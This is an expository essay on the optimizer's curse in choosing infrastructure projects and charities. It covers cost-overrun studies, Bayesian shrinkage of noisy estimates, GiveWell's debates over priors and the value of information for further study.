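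They compare these results with a review of 21 studies, in which average cost overruns ranged from 0% to 50%, and conclude that selection alone could produce overruns of the recorded size. This is plausible for some types of project but not others. Road construction cost overruns average 20%, with a standard deviation of about 30%, so the simulation could account for most of the average overrun. Errors in rail passenger forecasts have about the same standard deviation, but the lines attracted less than half the forecast traffic, and selection as strong as in the simulation would explain only a small part of that shortfall. The comparison is rough because the records cover only projects that governments built and measure errors against the forecast.

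The road traffic data do not match the simulation, which implies that with errors of 25%, forecasts for the chosen roads should overstate traffic by more than 10%. In the newer sample, traffic was only about 6% below forecast, and in the older one it was above forecast. This may be because governments give less weight to traffic forecasts when choosing roads than the simulation assumes. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite some studies that find benefit-cost ratios influence which projects go ahead, and others that find little or no influence.

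The simulation may also understate the effect. The official figures for the 461 projects are estimates, so they vary more than the true values do. Eliasson and Fosgerau found that the overestimate grows as the projects become more alike, because errors then make the good ones harder to identify. If the true ratios are closer together than the official ones, errors of 0.3 would produce overestimates of more than 15%.

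The two economists say there is substantial evidence that promoters deceive governments. But they argue that a record of overruns cannot establish deception, because honest forecasts can be followed by the same overruns.

### Why a uniform uplift leaves the ranking unchanged

The official remedy for overruns is an uplift, which raises forecast costs by the average past error. Suppose two projects have benefit-cost ratios of 2.0 and 1.5. Raising all costs by 30% lowers these to 1.54 and 1.15. Every ratio falls by the same proportion, so the order stays the same. A government that builds a fixed number of projects will build the same ones. With a fixed budget it will build fewer, dropping those with the lowest ratios.

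The uplift still makes the total cost more predictable, as Eliasson and Fosgerau point out, and it keeps out projects whose benefit-cost ratios fall below one once it is applied. But it doesn't separate the good projects near the top of the list from those that rank there only because their estimates were too favourable.

Applying the same percentage uplift to every option's costs preserves rankings by benefit-cost ratio but can change rankings by net benefit, which is the usual measure for mutually exclusive designs. Suppose a tunnel has benefits of £300 million and costs of £180 million, and a bridge has benefits of £150 million and costs of £40 million. The tunnel has the higher net benefit, £120 million against £110 million. After a 30% uplift to both costs, the bridge has the higher net benefit, £98 million against £66 million.

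Applying different uplifts to different types of project can also change their ranking by benefit-cost ratio. Eliasson and Fosgerau expect this to improve the choice when the bias of each type is known, but correcting for bias alone can make the choice worse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö describe a choice among twenty options. Ten vary widely in true value, and their estimates are 2 units too high on average but have small random errors. The other ten are similar in true value, and their estimates are only 0.1 too high on average, but the random errors are ten times as large. These noisy options already tend to have the highest estimates. Correcting each group for its own bias subtracts 2 units from the first group's estimates and almost nothing from the noisy ones, so a noisy option is chosen even more often. The average true value of the chosen option falls by about 0.4, because the correction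 doesn't account for how noisy each estimate is.

Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish projects from their first appearance in a national plan. Estimated costs rose by 28% on average for projects that moved from early to late planning, but by only 7% between the go-ahead and completion. For most projects the cost changed little or not at all, while for a minority it rose enormously. Adding an average uplift to every estimate therefore overstates the cost of most projects and still greatly understates the cost of the worst ones. Eliasson adds that Sweden very rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan. Projects are therefore effectively chosen on their earliest estimates, and the more accurate ones at the go-ahead come too late to affect the choice.

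### Better than random is a low standard

Eliasson and Fosgerau also use their results to defend cost-benefit analysis, which Flyvbjerg had described as a case of "garbage in, garbage out". They argue that projects chosen by forecast are better on average than projects chosen at random, however noisy the forecasts are. In their simulation, the average true benefit-cost ratio of the 100 chosen projects stayed well above that of all 461, even when forecast errors were large.

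This shows that the forecasts are useful, but not that the chosen projects are worth building. In the nine-project example used earlier to compare unbiased and calibrated estimates, the average project lost £6 million, and the three with positive estimates gained £2 million in total. If every project were worth £2 million less, the same three would still have positive estimates, but together they would lose £4 million. Three projects picked at random would together lose £24 million on average. The county would therefore have done better to build nothing, even though the forecasts were very informative.

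The defence also assumes that every project's forecast error comes from the same distribution. If some forecasts are much noisier than others, choosing the project with the highest estimate can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose a county can afford one of three projects, all with unbiased estimates. Resurfacing a road is worth £5 million, and its estimate is accurate to within £1 million. Each of two tunnels would lose £5 million, but their estimates are independently £20 million too high or too low with even odds. There is a 75% chance that at least one tunnel appears to be worth £15 million, and the county then builds a tunnel. On average, choosing the highest estimate loses £2.5 million, while picking one of the three by lottery loses £1.7 million.

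Errors this unequal are extreme, but cost changes in Eliasson's Swedish data do vary greatly from project to project. The fourth proposition becomes less reassuring as the noise varies more and the true values vary less.

### Separating bias from selection in Californian contracts

Selection and biased forecasts could each produce a record of overruns. To find out how much each contributes, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied 5,610 highway construction contracts that California's Department of Transportation (Caltrans) awarded between 2000 and 2014. Contractors submitted sealed bids, and the lowest bid won in 86% of cases. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion and the final payments $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion, or 11%. Payments rose above the bids when a job needed more material than the engineers had estimated, or when work had to be added.

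Comparing winning bids with final payments is not enough to measure bias, because the data include overestimated options that were chosen but not underestimated options that lost. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö show this with 100 simulated decisions, each with three to ten options. The estimates were 0.2 units too high on average, with random errors of 0.5. The chosen options fell short of their estimates by a total of 45 units, of which the built-in bias accounted for 20, or 44%. An analysis of the chosen options alone put the bias at 0.45 per decision, which attributes the whole shortfall to bias.

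In another of their simulations, six business units make their own estimates and compete for funds in 500 decisions. One unit's estimates are unbiased but noisy, yet it looks like the third most biased of the six when judged only by its winning proposals. A manager who used winning proposals to identify and penalise optimistic forecasters would penalise that unit for its noise.

We don't know what the losing bidders for the Californian contracts would have ended up charging, so Vilkkumaa and Liesiö use the 131 contracts that attracted only one bid. With a single bid there is no selection among bidders, so the average gap between bid and payment measures bias directly. These bids were too low on average, and raising them by 2.7% would correct the bias. Their random error had a standard deviation of about 13%.

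They then assumed that bids on all the other contracts had the same bias and the same random error. For each contract they used expectation maximisation to estimate the average and spread of the true costs across bidders. This method starts with a guess at both figures, uses the guess and the bids to fill in the losing bidders' unknown costs, and recalculates the figures from the completed data. It repeats the last two steps until the figures stop changing.

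| Source of the overrun | $ billion | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic bias | 0.67 | 24% | 0–45% |
| Selection | 1.85 | 67% | 49–82% |
| Unexplained | 0.25 | 9% | 3–20% |

Raising every bid by 2.7% would have removed $0.67 billion of the overrun. Also using a Bayesian method to adjust each bid for its noise would have removed another $1.85 billion.

The intervals are wide because much depends on 131 contracts, and several assumptions could lead the method to overstate selection. A contractor who expects competition has more reason than one without rivals to bid low and make up the money later on extra work. If contractors did this, bids on the competitive contracts were more biased than the single bids, and the method counts the difference as selection. The bidders on a contract also price the same list of quantities from Caltrans's engineers, so when the engineers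 underestimate the asphalt, every bid is too low. The model treats all errors as independent, although shared errors like this do not help one bidder beat another.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also assume that the logarithms of the bids and their errors follow bell curves, and they cite two statistical tests in support. But a tiny p-value in such tests is evidence against a bell curve, and the p-values they report are tiny, 0.0005 for the single-bid contracts. A few extreme contracts may have inflated the estimate of the noise, which would again make selection look more important than it was.

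The 24% also applies only to hiring a contractor for a job that a public agency has already decided to do. We can infer little from it about the forecasts that governments use when they decide whether to build, where promoters have more room to exaggerate and the errors are larger. Still, even at the upper end of the interval, bias explains less than half of the Californian overrun. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö conclude that penalties for biased forecasters, which Flyvbjerg and others have proposed, would probably do little in a case like this and could demoralise estimators. They recommend that agencies keep the estimates for the options they reject, because bias and selection are very hard to tell apart without them.

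## Adjusting estimates for how noisy they are

In the Californian contracts, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attributed about 24% of the overrun to systematic bias. Raising every bid by the same percentage removes that part but leaves the larger part, which came from selection. To remove that too, an agency has to adjust each estimate by an amount that depends on how noisy it is.

In the nine-project example, halving the distance between each estimate and the list's average turned unbiased estimates into calibrated ones. One half was the right fraction for those projects, but in general the fraction depends on how much the projects' true values differ and how large the errors are.

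### The shrinkage formula

Suppose the true net benefits of the projects on a county's list follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Statisticians call this curve the prior, because it describes what the county knows about a project before anyone estimates it. Each estimate $V$ is the true value $m$ plus an independent error drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $t$.

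Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible true value once the estimate is in. It is proportional to how common that value is on the list, multiplied by how often a project of that value would get the estimate $V$:

$$p(m \mid V) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(m-\mu)^2}{2s^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(V-m)^2}{2t^2}\right)$$

As a function of $m$, this product is another bell curve, so its average lies at its peak. Setting the slope to zero gives the position of the peak:

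$$\frac{m-\mu}{s^2} = \frac{V-m}{t^2}$$

Solving for $m$ gives the adjusted value:

$$E[m \mid V] = \mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}\,(V-\mu)$$

The fraction is the weight on the estimate, and it falls from near one toward zero as the errors grow relative to the real differences between projects. In the nine-project example, the true values and the errors had the same spread, so the weight was one half. If the estimates are also biased, the county subtracts the bias from $V$ first.

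The true value still varies around the adjusted value, with a standard deviation of $st/\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$. When $s$ and $t$ are both £10 million, that is about £7 million, so the county will still often find that a project is worth millions of pounds more or less than its adjusted value.

Choosing projects by their adjusted values removes the disappointment on average. The county's estimates determine which project has the highest adjusted value. That adjusted value is the project's average true value given those estimates, so the gap between its adjusted and true values averages zero. This holds for any set of estimates the county might have received. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove this without assuming bell curves. The earlier example with a £20 million bar is consistent with their result, since the forecasts of the chosen projects averaged £26.4 million and their true values averaged exactly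 half of that.

A choice can be poor even if it causes no disappointment on average. For example, a county would not be disappointed on average if it ignored its estimates, valued every project at the list average and picked one by lottery. Shrinkage uses the information in the estimates. If the prior and the error sizes are right, picking the project with the highest shrunken estimate has at least as high an expected value as any other way of choosing from the same estimates.

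### When the ranking changes

Suppose the prior has a mean of £0 and a standard deviation of £10 million, and two projects have estimates with different amounts of noise.

| Project | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 0.8 | 16 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 0.2 | 6 |

Project B has the higher estimate, but A is the better choice, and there is only a 16% chance that B is truly worth more. B would need an estimate of 80 to be as good a choice as A.

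If every estimate is equally noisy and every project has the same prior, all the weights are equal and shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. It can still change how many projects the county builds, as in the nine-project example, where the average project lost money. Different priors can change the ranking even when the noise is equal. If a road and a tunnel both have an estimate of 10 and a weight of one half, but roads are worth 5 on average and tunnels −5, the adjusted values are 7.5 for the road and 2.5 for the tunnel.

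Unequal noise also explains why correcting for bias alone made the choice worse in Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's example with twenty options. For the ten accurately estimated options, the standard deviation is 4 for the true values and 1 for the errors, so the right weight on the estimates is 94%. For the ten noisy options, the standard deviations are 1 and 10 respectively, so the right weight is 1%. The table shows the results of many such choices.

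| Estimates used for the choice | Chance of choosing a noisy option | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 88% | 1.1 |
| Corrected for bias only | 93% | 0.7 |
| Corrected for bias, then shrunk | under 1% | 6.0 |

A decision maker who knew every true value would get 6.2 on average, so shrinkage recovers nearly all the value lost to noise. A noisy option with an estimate of 15 has an adjusted value of about 0.15 and is almost never chosen.

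### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

The same problem arises for donors who compare charities. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky set out the position of GiveWell, an organisation he co-founded that researches charities and directs donations to the most cost-effective ones. He criticised a common line of reasoning, in which a donor multiplies several guesses together to estimate the good $V$ that a programme does per dollar. She admits that the estimate is very rough but thinks it is as likely to be too low as too high, so she treats $V$ as the expected value. She reasons that even if the charity wastes three-quarters of its money, a quarter of $V$ is still excellent.

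Karnofsky objects that taking estimates at face value gives a wild guess the same weight as a careful estimate. The right cut depends on how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from what such programmes usually achieve, so a flat 75% cut may be too large or too small.

Karnofsky illustrates the idea with reviews. Most people would trust a restaurant that averages 4.75 stars over 200 reviews more than one that averages 5 stars over three. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one that averages 4.75 over 200 reviews scores 4.70. This is equivalent to the shrinkage formula with a weight of $n/(n+10)$ on a beer's own average, where $n$ is its number of reviews. That weight is right if the variance among reviews of the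 same beer is ten times the variance in quality among beers. Karnofsky notes that the site gave no reason for using ten. He believes that it once used a higher number, and that lowering it changed the rankings dramatically.

The formula has a striking consequence for extravagant claims. Measure value in standard deviations of the prior, with the average at zero, and suppose an estimate of $X$ is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of $X$ too. The adjusted value is

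$$\frac{X}{1+X^2}$$

After shrinkage, an estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes 0.1 and an estimate of 100 becomes 0.01, so past a certain point a larger claim is worth less. Karnofsky uses this against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless you hand over $10. If you take the claimed number literally, the stranger can always name one large enough to outweigh your disbelief. With shrinkage, raising the number eventually makes the threat count for less.

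This result requires the error to grow in proportion to the estimate. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, another group that recommended charities, questioned this in the comments on a follow-up post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. He suggested that the standard deviation might be $X/2$ or $\sqrt{X}$ instead. With $\sqrt{X}$, the adjusted value is $X/(1+X)$, which keeps rising as the estimate grows. Karnofsky answered that for back-of-the-envelope figures, the chance that the programme is really no better than average should stay the same however large the estimate is, which requires proportional errors. Whichever of the three assumptions is right, the adjusted value never exceeds one standard deviation, so a very rough estimate can't show that a programme is exceptional.

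More evidence can raise the adjusted value. If $K$ independent estimates all equal $X$, and each is as rough as before, the adjusted value becomes $KX/(K+X^2)$. When $X$ is 10, one estimate gives an adjusted value of 0.1, four give 0.4 and twenty-five give 2. Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, a donor gains more from checking a charity's story from different angles than from refining a single calculation. He warned that separate cost-effectiveness estimates are seldom independent, because analysts tend to use the same background data and make the same simplifications.

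Ord agreed with much of the 2011 post but thought it treated two questions as one: whether to choose the option with the highest expected value, and how to calculate that value. Karnofsky's examples count only against calculating it badly. An adjusted estimate is itself an expected value, so a donor who ranks charities by it is still maximising expected value.

### How much depends on the prior

The formula requires values for $\mu$ and $s$, which Karnofsky admitted he could not supply. The prior for a deworming charity might be based on other deworming charities, health charities, all charities or everything people do to help others, and nobody had the figures for any of these. He preferred to rely on his intuition, and said so openly, because he thought it reflected more information than any prior he could write down and justify.

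David Barry, a reader of the 2011 post, showed how much the choice can matter. He started from a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, costs about $100 per life saved. He assumed that this figure described the top 5% of charities in the field and that cost-effectiveness follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The typical charity's cost then depends on how widely charities differ. The middle column gives his results, and the last column gives the cost per life, under the same assumptions, for a donor who spreads her money evenly across all the charities.

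| Range covering the middle 95% of charities | Cost per life at the median charity | Cost per life across all charities |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $260 | $220 |
| 100-fold | $670 | $340 |
| 1,000-fold | $1,700 | $390 |
| 10,000-fold | $4,500 | $320 |

Barry concluded that the prior is very important. That is true for the median charity, whose cost per life saved varies by a factor of 17 across the four priors. But a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible should care about the average number of lives saved per dollar, which varies by less than a factor of two. This average is stable because of a few extremely cost-effective charities. Under the widest prior, half of the lives saved come from the best 1% of charities, which save a life for $22 or less. If no such charities exist, the estimate of $320 per life is far too low.

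The shape of the prior's upper tail can therefore decide the result. Carl Shulman objected to Karnofsky's bell curve on these grounds in the comments on the follow-up post. Under a bell curve, only one charity in hundreds of billions would be seven standard deviations above the middle. Someone who held that prior could never believe that a charity was 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile, because an error or a hoax would always be more likely. Yet smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution in farming seem to have been that much better than typical giving. Karnofsky agreed that a plain bell curve was unreasonable for lives saved and said he had used one for simplicity. He defended a bell curve on a logarithmic scale instead. Ord thought that even this had too thin an upper tail and left out programmes that do harm.

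In a simple example, the prior for projects' true values has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 3. Two variations each change one of these assumptions. In the first, 1% of projects are exceptional, and their true values have a standard deviation of 10. In the second, 1% of estimates contain a blunder, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10.

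| Assumption | Adjusted value of an estimate of 10 | Adjusted value of an estimate of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curves throughout | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% of projects are exceptional | 2.8 | 18.3 |
| 1% of estimates contain a blunder | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The same estimate of 20 is either almost exactly right or almost worthless, depending on whether exceptional projects are more common than exceptional mistakes. Ordinary projects with ordinary errors provide hardly any evidence about which is more common.

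Some of Karnofsky's charts have the same difficulty. In one, the prior has a mean of 0, the estimate is 10, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The formula returns 5, which is five standard deviations from each. A commenter on a copy of GiveWell's post on the discussion site Less Wrong objected that this prior and estimate can't both be right. Under the model, a gap that large has a probability of around one in a trillion, so anyone who sees one should suspect the model before averaging the two numbers. Others replied that the charts were only meant to make the adjustment visible. That is a fair defence of the charts, but it is still worth checking whether the prior and estimate are compatible before applying the formula.

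### Smith's doubt that a general correction exists

Christian Smith, who ran GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of his roughly two and a half years there, argued in 2019 that Bayesian adjustment often can't do what its supporters promise. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he calls it a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that needs something nobody has. The adjustment needs a record of past estimates alongside carefully measured results. Most philanthropic programmes have no such record, and some of the causes donors consider are entirely new.

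Smith thinks the usual substitutes fail. One is to treat all outcomes as equally likely when nothing is known about them, but ignorance is not a probability distribution. Another is to write down a hunch as a number. He describes guessing the odds of a far-off technology at 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, then settling on 1 in 1,000, with no real basis for any of them. He also rejects Karnofsky's intuitive prior. He argues that Karnofsky could do the calculation formally if he could describe his prior, and sees no reason to call the process Bayesian if he can't. Smith supports the process but calls it ordinary critical thinking.

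Smith recommends distrusting models in conditions where they haven't been tested, evaluating an option with several models, and funding projects whose results donors can observe. He offers no formula to replace the one he criticises, but he grants that shrinkage may be an excellent solution for organisations with plenty of data on both estimates and outcomes. Road agencies have records of traffic forecasts and contract costs, so they come much closer to that than most charities do.

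### Estimating the prior from past projects

Where such records exist, an agency can use them to estimate the prior without knowing the true value of any project on its current list, an approach statisticians call empirical Bayes. If errors are independent of true values, the variance of the estimates is $s^2+t^2$. The agency can calculate this variance from the estimates on its list, estimate $t$ from past forecast errors, and subtract $t^2$ to get $s^2$. The average estimate, after any correction for bias, gives $\mu$.

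Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of 14.1 and past errors had one of 10. The variance of the estimates is about 200, of which errors account for 100, so $s$ is 10 and the weight is one half. If the errors really have a standard deviation of 12, they account for 144, and the weight should be 28%. Errors 20% larger than recorded therefore nearly halve the correct weight, so the records of past errors need to be accurate.

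The data used to estimate the prior also need to include rejected options. In Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's 100 simulated decisions, the true values had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A standard regression on the chosen options alone gave a mean of 4.01 and a standard deviation of 0.61, while their own method, which also uses the rejected options' estimates, gave 3.00 and 0.99. An option with an estimate of 1.2 should have an adjusted value of 1.4, but the figures from the chosen options alone would raise it to 1.9. An agency that builds its prior only from completed projects will therefore overvalue poor proposals.

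Empirical Bayes settles where the prior should come from only for projects that resemble the others on the list. For a bridge of a new type, somebody still has to decide which projects it resembles. The shape of the prior's tail also remains a problem, because data on a few hundred ordinary roads provide little information about extraordinary ones.

*Inference on Winners* (2024), by the economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, corrects the winner's estimate without a prior by accounting for the fact that it won. Suppose the winner's estimate is 20 and the loser's is 18, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5. The winner could only have won with an estimate above 18, so the method finds the true value for which 20 would be the median of its possible estimates above 18. That value is about 12.8. If the loser's estimate had been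 10, selection would have mattered little, and the corrected figure would have been 19.8.

Whatever the true value is, this corrected figure is as likely to be too high as too low. Like an unbiased estimate, it isn't necessarily calibrated. It can also be extreme when the winning and losing estimates are close. If the losing estimate were 19.9, the corrected figure for the winner would be below −150. Andrews and colleagues therefore also develop hybrid methods that limit the size of the correction. The method suits a government that has already chosen an option and wants a budget figure that doesn't tend to be too high. It doesn't replace shrinkage for making the choice, because it corrects the winner's estimate but doesn't assess whether a different option should have won.

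### What GiveWell does now

Several entrants in GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its work said that GiveWell was exposed to the optimizer's curse. It responded in December 2023 with *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, which its December 2024 research strategy still cites. GiveWell uses judgement to adjust the individual inputs to its models and does not shrink the final estimate. For example, one trial found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult income by 10%. Nobody has replicated the result, and it looks too large given the small effects on schooling, so GiveWell counts only 13% of it, or a 1.3% gain. It applies a 74% weight to the trials of vitamin A supplements and takes the trials of seasonal malaria medicine roughly at face value.

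One contest winner, Noah Haber, wanted GiveWell to rank programmes by a cautious low estimate. GiveWell replied that this would penalise uncertain programmes twice, since it already discounts its inputs for uncertainty. It also thinks its staff can judge a plausible effect on income more reliably than a plausible cost-effectiveness for a whole programme.

There is also a mathematical case for adjusting each input separately. Suppose two programmes each look four times as cost-effective as usual, one because its costs are low and the other because a trial found a large effect. If the cost data should get a weight of 90% and the trial a weight of 10%, both on a logarithmic scale, the adjusted estimates are 3.5 times the usual figure for the first programme and 1.15 times for the second. Applying a single weight to the final figures would leave them equal. The advantage disappears if the weights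 are badly wrong, and GiveWell says it can't check most of them because it never observes the true effects.

Adjusting inputs also works only if none is missed. GiveWell found that it had been using raw test results for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, which makes nets less effective. In many countries the results ranged from 0% to 100%. GiveWell had averaged them country by country, which led it to cut the value of nets by 59% in Chad and by 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. It thought noise explained most of the difference and that it might have been sending too little money to Chad. It proposed pulling each country's figure towards a regional average.

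A large discount may correct for something other than noise. In the vitamin A trials, deaths among young children fell by 19% on average, but GiveWell now models a fall of 1% to 11%, depending on the place. In a GiveWell podcast from March 2026, the researcher Stephan Guyenet said that most of the cut reflects changed conditions. Measles and vitamin A deficiency have become less common since the trials, most of which date from the 1980s and 1990s. Larger trials at the time would have reduced the noise but would not have made the results more applicable today.

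GiveWell has also begun to compare its forecasts with results, which could give it the records that Smith found missing. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers two grants in Nigeria. GiveWell now estimates that a vaccination grant prevented 7,900 deaths, rather than the 4,300 it had forecast, because the cost per child was half what it had expected. It expects a vitamin A grant to prevent about 450 deaths, rather than the 2,200 it had forecast. After this experience, it became more cautious about reacting to noisy state-level data.

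A GiveWell webinar of June 2026, *Looking Back to Give Better*, added three cases. A grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was about as cost-effective as forecast. A grant of around $65 million for chlorine dispensers reached roughly a third of the expected users, and GiveWell did not renew it. GiveWell also funded help for Tanzania's government in treating pneumonia, but could not say with confidence how much difference its money had made.

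Misses by factors of two, three and five are large enough for shrinkage to matter, but five grants that GiveWell did not pick at random are too few to estimate the spread of its errors. The measured results are also uncertain. Within two weeks of publishing the first lookbacks, GiveWell found a mistake that had roughly halved its estimate of the deaths prevented by vaccination. By August 2026 it was paying for independent checks, such as blood tests in Burkina Faso to see whether parents gave their children the later doses of malaria medicine. Checks like these reduce the error, so the estimates need less shrinking. But lookbacks cover only the grants GiveWell made, and a prior built from them alone would have the same flaw as one built from winning bids.

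## How often noise reverses a decision, and what that costs

Independent checks like those GiveWell now funds cost money, and so do a second traffic survey or extra boreholes along the route of a tunnel. For a county that has yet to decide, such a study is worth its price only if it might change the decision. Its value depends on how likely the current estimate is to lead to the wrong decision, and on how much the county would lose as a result.

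### The chance that the sign is wrong

Let $m$ now stand for a calibrated estimate of a project's net benefit, and suppose that the true net benefit follows a bell curve around $m$ with standard deviation $s$. The county builds if $m$ is positive. With hindsight this is a mistake if the true value lies on the other side of zero, and the chance of that is

$$P(\text{wrong sign}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right)$$

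where $|m|$ is the size of the estimate without its sign, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve (mean zero, standard deviation one) that lies below $z$. The chance depends only on how many standard deviations separate the estimate from zero.

Suppose a road and a tunnel each have an estimated net benefit of £10 million, with a standard deviation of £10 million for the road and £40 million for the tunnel. The chance of losing money is 16% for the road and 40% for the tunnel.

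The formula works only with a calibrated estimate, and raw estimates make decisions look safer than they are. Suppose the projects on a list are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of £10 million, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. A project with a raw estimate of £20 million then has an adjusted value of £10 million, with a standard deviation of about £7 million, so the chance of a loss is 8%. Using the raw estimate of £20 million and the error of £10 million in the formula would give 2%.

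Fossen (2025), in slides for the Norwegian road authority, describes a simulation tool that reports the chance of a positive net benefit alongside the usual point estimate. The tool assumes a standard deviation of 33% for both the benefits to road users and the investment cost. If the errors in benefits and cost are independent and the estimates are calibrated, a road with a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 1.2 has a 35% chance of a negative net benefit. The chance falls to 9% at a ratio of 2 and to 3% at a ratio of 3.

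Welde, Tveter and Odeck (2024), in *Nytte-kostnadsanalyser*, ran 1,000 simulations for each of three planned Norwegian roads, varying the traffic, the costs, the value of travel time and other inputs. One road, with a forecast loss of 2.5 kroner per krone of public money, lost money in every simulation. Another, with a forecast gain of 0.2 kroner, lost money in about 30%. The article also reports a chance of over 30% for a road with a forecast gain of 0.8 kroner, but the ranges it gives imply a chance of roughly 14% for that road and 50% for the one with the smaller gain. The exact odds are therefore doubtful, but on either set of figures a road with a positive forecast can easily lose money.

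### What perfect information is worth

A frequent mistake may still be a cheap one. The expected value of perfect information measures what the county would gain, on average, from learning the true value before it decides. If $m$ is positive, the county would build anyway, so the knowledge helps only when the true value $x$ is negative, and it then saves the county a loss of $-x$. Averaging that saving over the bell curve gives

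$$\text{EVPI} = \int_{-\infty}^{0} (-x)\,\frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right)dx = s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) - |m|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right)$$

where $\varphi(z) = e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$. If $m$ is negative, the county would reject the project, and the knowledge helps when the true value is positive. The bell curve is symmetric, so the same formula covers both cases.

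The formula gives £0.8 million for the road (10 × 0.242 − 10 × 0.159) and £11.5 million for the tunnel (40 × 0.387 − 10 × 0.401). The table adds two more projects with the same £10 million estimate.

| Standard deviation (£ million) | Chance of a loss | Average size of the loss, if there is one (£ million) | Value of perfect information (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| 10 (road) | 16% | 5.3 | 0.8 |
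| 20 | 31% | 12.8 | 4.0 |
| 40 (tunnel) | 40% | 28.5 | 11.5 |

The tunnel is two and a half times as likely as the road to lose money, but information about the tunnel is worth nearly fourteen times as much, because the tunnel's losses are also much larger. The county shouldn't pay £1 million for a study of the road, however good the study is, but a very good survey for the tunnel would be well worth £5 million. Perfect information about the tunnel is worth more than the tunnel's expected net benefit of £10 million.

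A wide spread alone does not make information valuable. If the tunnel's estimate were £100 million with the same standard deviation of £40 million, the county would almost certainly be right to build it, and perfect information would be worth only about £80,000. If the estimate were −£10 million, perfect information would again be worth £11.5 million, because the county would be turning down a project with a 40% chance of being worth building. An agency that studies only the projects it plans to build will miss cases like this.

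### Studies that leave some of the error

No real study removes all the uncertainty, so the value of perfect information is the most that any study could be worth. A study that costs more than this is not worth buying, and a cheaper one is worth buying only if it is accurate enough to justify its price.

Suppose a new study would produce an independent estimate whose error has a standard deviation of $t$. The county would combine the result with what it already knows, using the shrinkage formula. It can't know the outcome in advance, but it can work out how far its own estimate is likely to move. Seen from today, the updated estimate follows a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation

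$$r = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}$$

The EVPI formula gives the expected value of a study when $r$ replaces $s$. A study of the tunnel with an error of £40 million, equal to the county's existing uncertainty, has an $r$ of £28 million and is worth £7.0 million, or 61% of the value of perfect information. A study of the road with an error of £10 million is worth £0.25 million, or 30% of the value of perfect information about the road. With an error of £40 million, the road study would be worth about £10 (not £10 million), because only an extraordinarily bad result would lead the county not to build.

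The county should also use the combined estimate to decide whether to build after the study. In the tunnel example, the old and new estimates get equal weight. If the study puts the net benefit at −£5 million, the combined estimate is +£2.5 million, and the county should still build. It should decide against building only if the study's estimate is below −£10 million.

Swedish cost records give a rough idea of what such work is worth. Eliasson compared the final costs of 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022 with two earlier estimates. The percentage deviations had a standard deviation of 36% for the estimate in the last national plan before the go-ahead, and 22% for the estimate at the go-ahead. As an example, a road might have benefits known to be £120 million and a planned cost of £100 million, after correcting for the average overrun. If the go-ahead estimate is calibrated, the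 expected cost will move between the two stages with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{36^2-22^2}$, or £28.5 million. There is a 24% chance that it will rise above the benefits, and the work done between the stages is worth £4.1 million.

This calculation uses bell curves, although the Swedish overruns have a long tail of very expensive projects. It also assumes that the government will cancel the road if the new estimate is bad, which rarely happens in Sweden. If the government will build a project regardless of the new estimate, the extra investigation can still improve the design and the budget, but it won't affect the decision to build.

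### Claxton's argument against waiting for significance

Health services decide about new treatments on similar evidence. Suppose a treatment costs £3,000 more per patient than the old one and adds an average of 0.2 years of healthy life, which the health service values at £20,000 a year. Its net benefit is £4,000 minus £3,000, or £1,000 per patient, which comes to £10 million for 10,000 patients. If the standard deviation of that total is also £10 million, the figures are the same as for the road. There is a 16% chance that the old treatment is better, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

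Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that the health service should adopt the treatment anyway. A decision maker who must choose between two treatments should take the one with the higher expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Insisting on significance would cost patients £10 million of expected benefit here. It would also make the choice depend on which treatment was in use first. If doctors already used the new treatment, the same data would give them no reason to switch to the old one.

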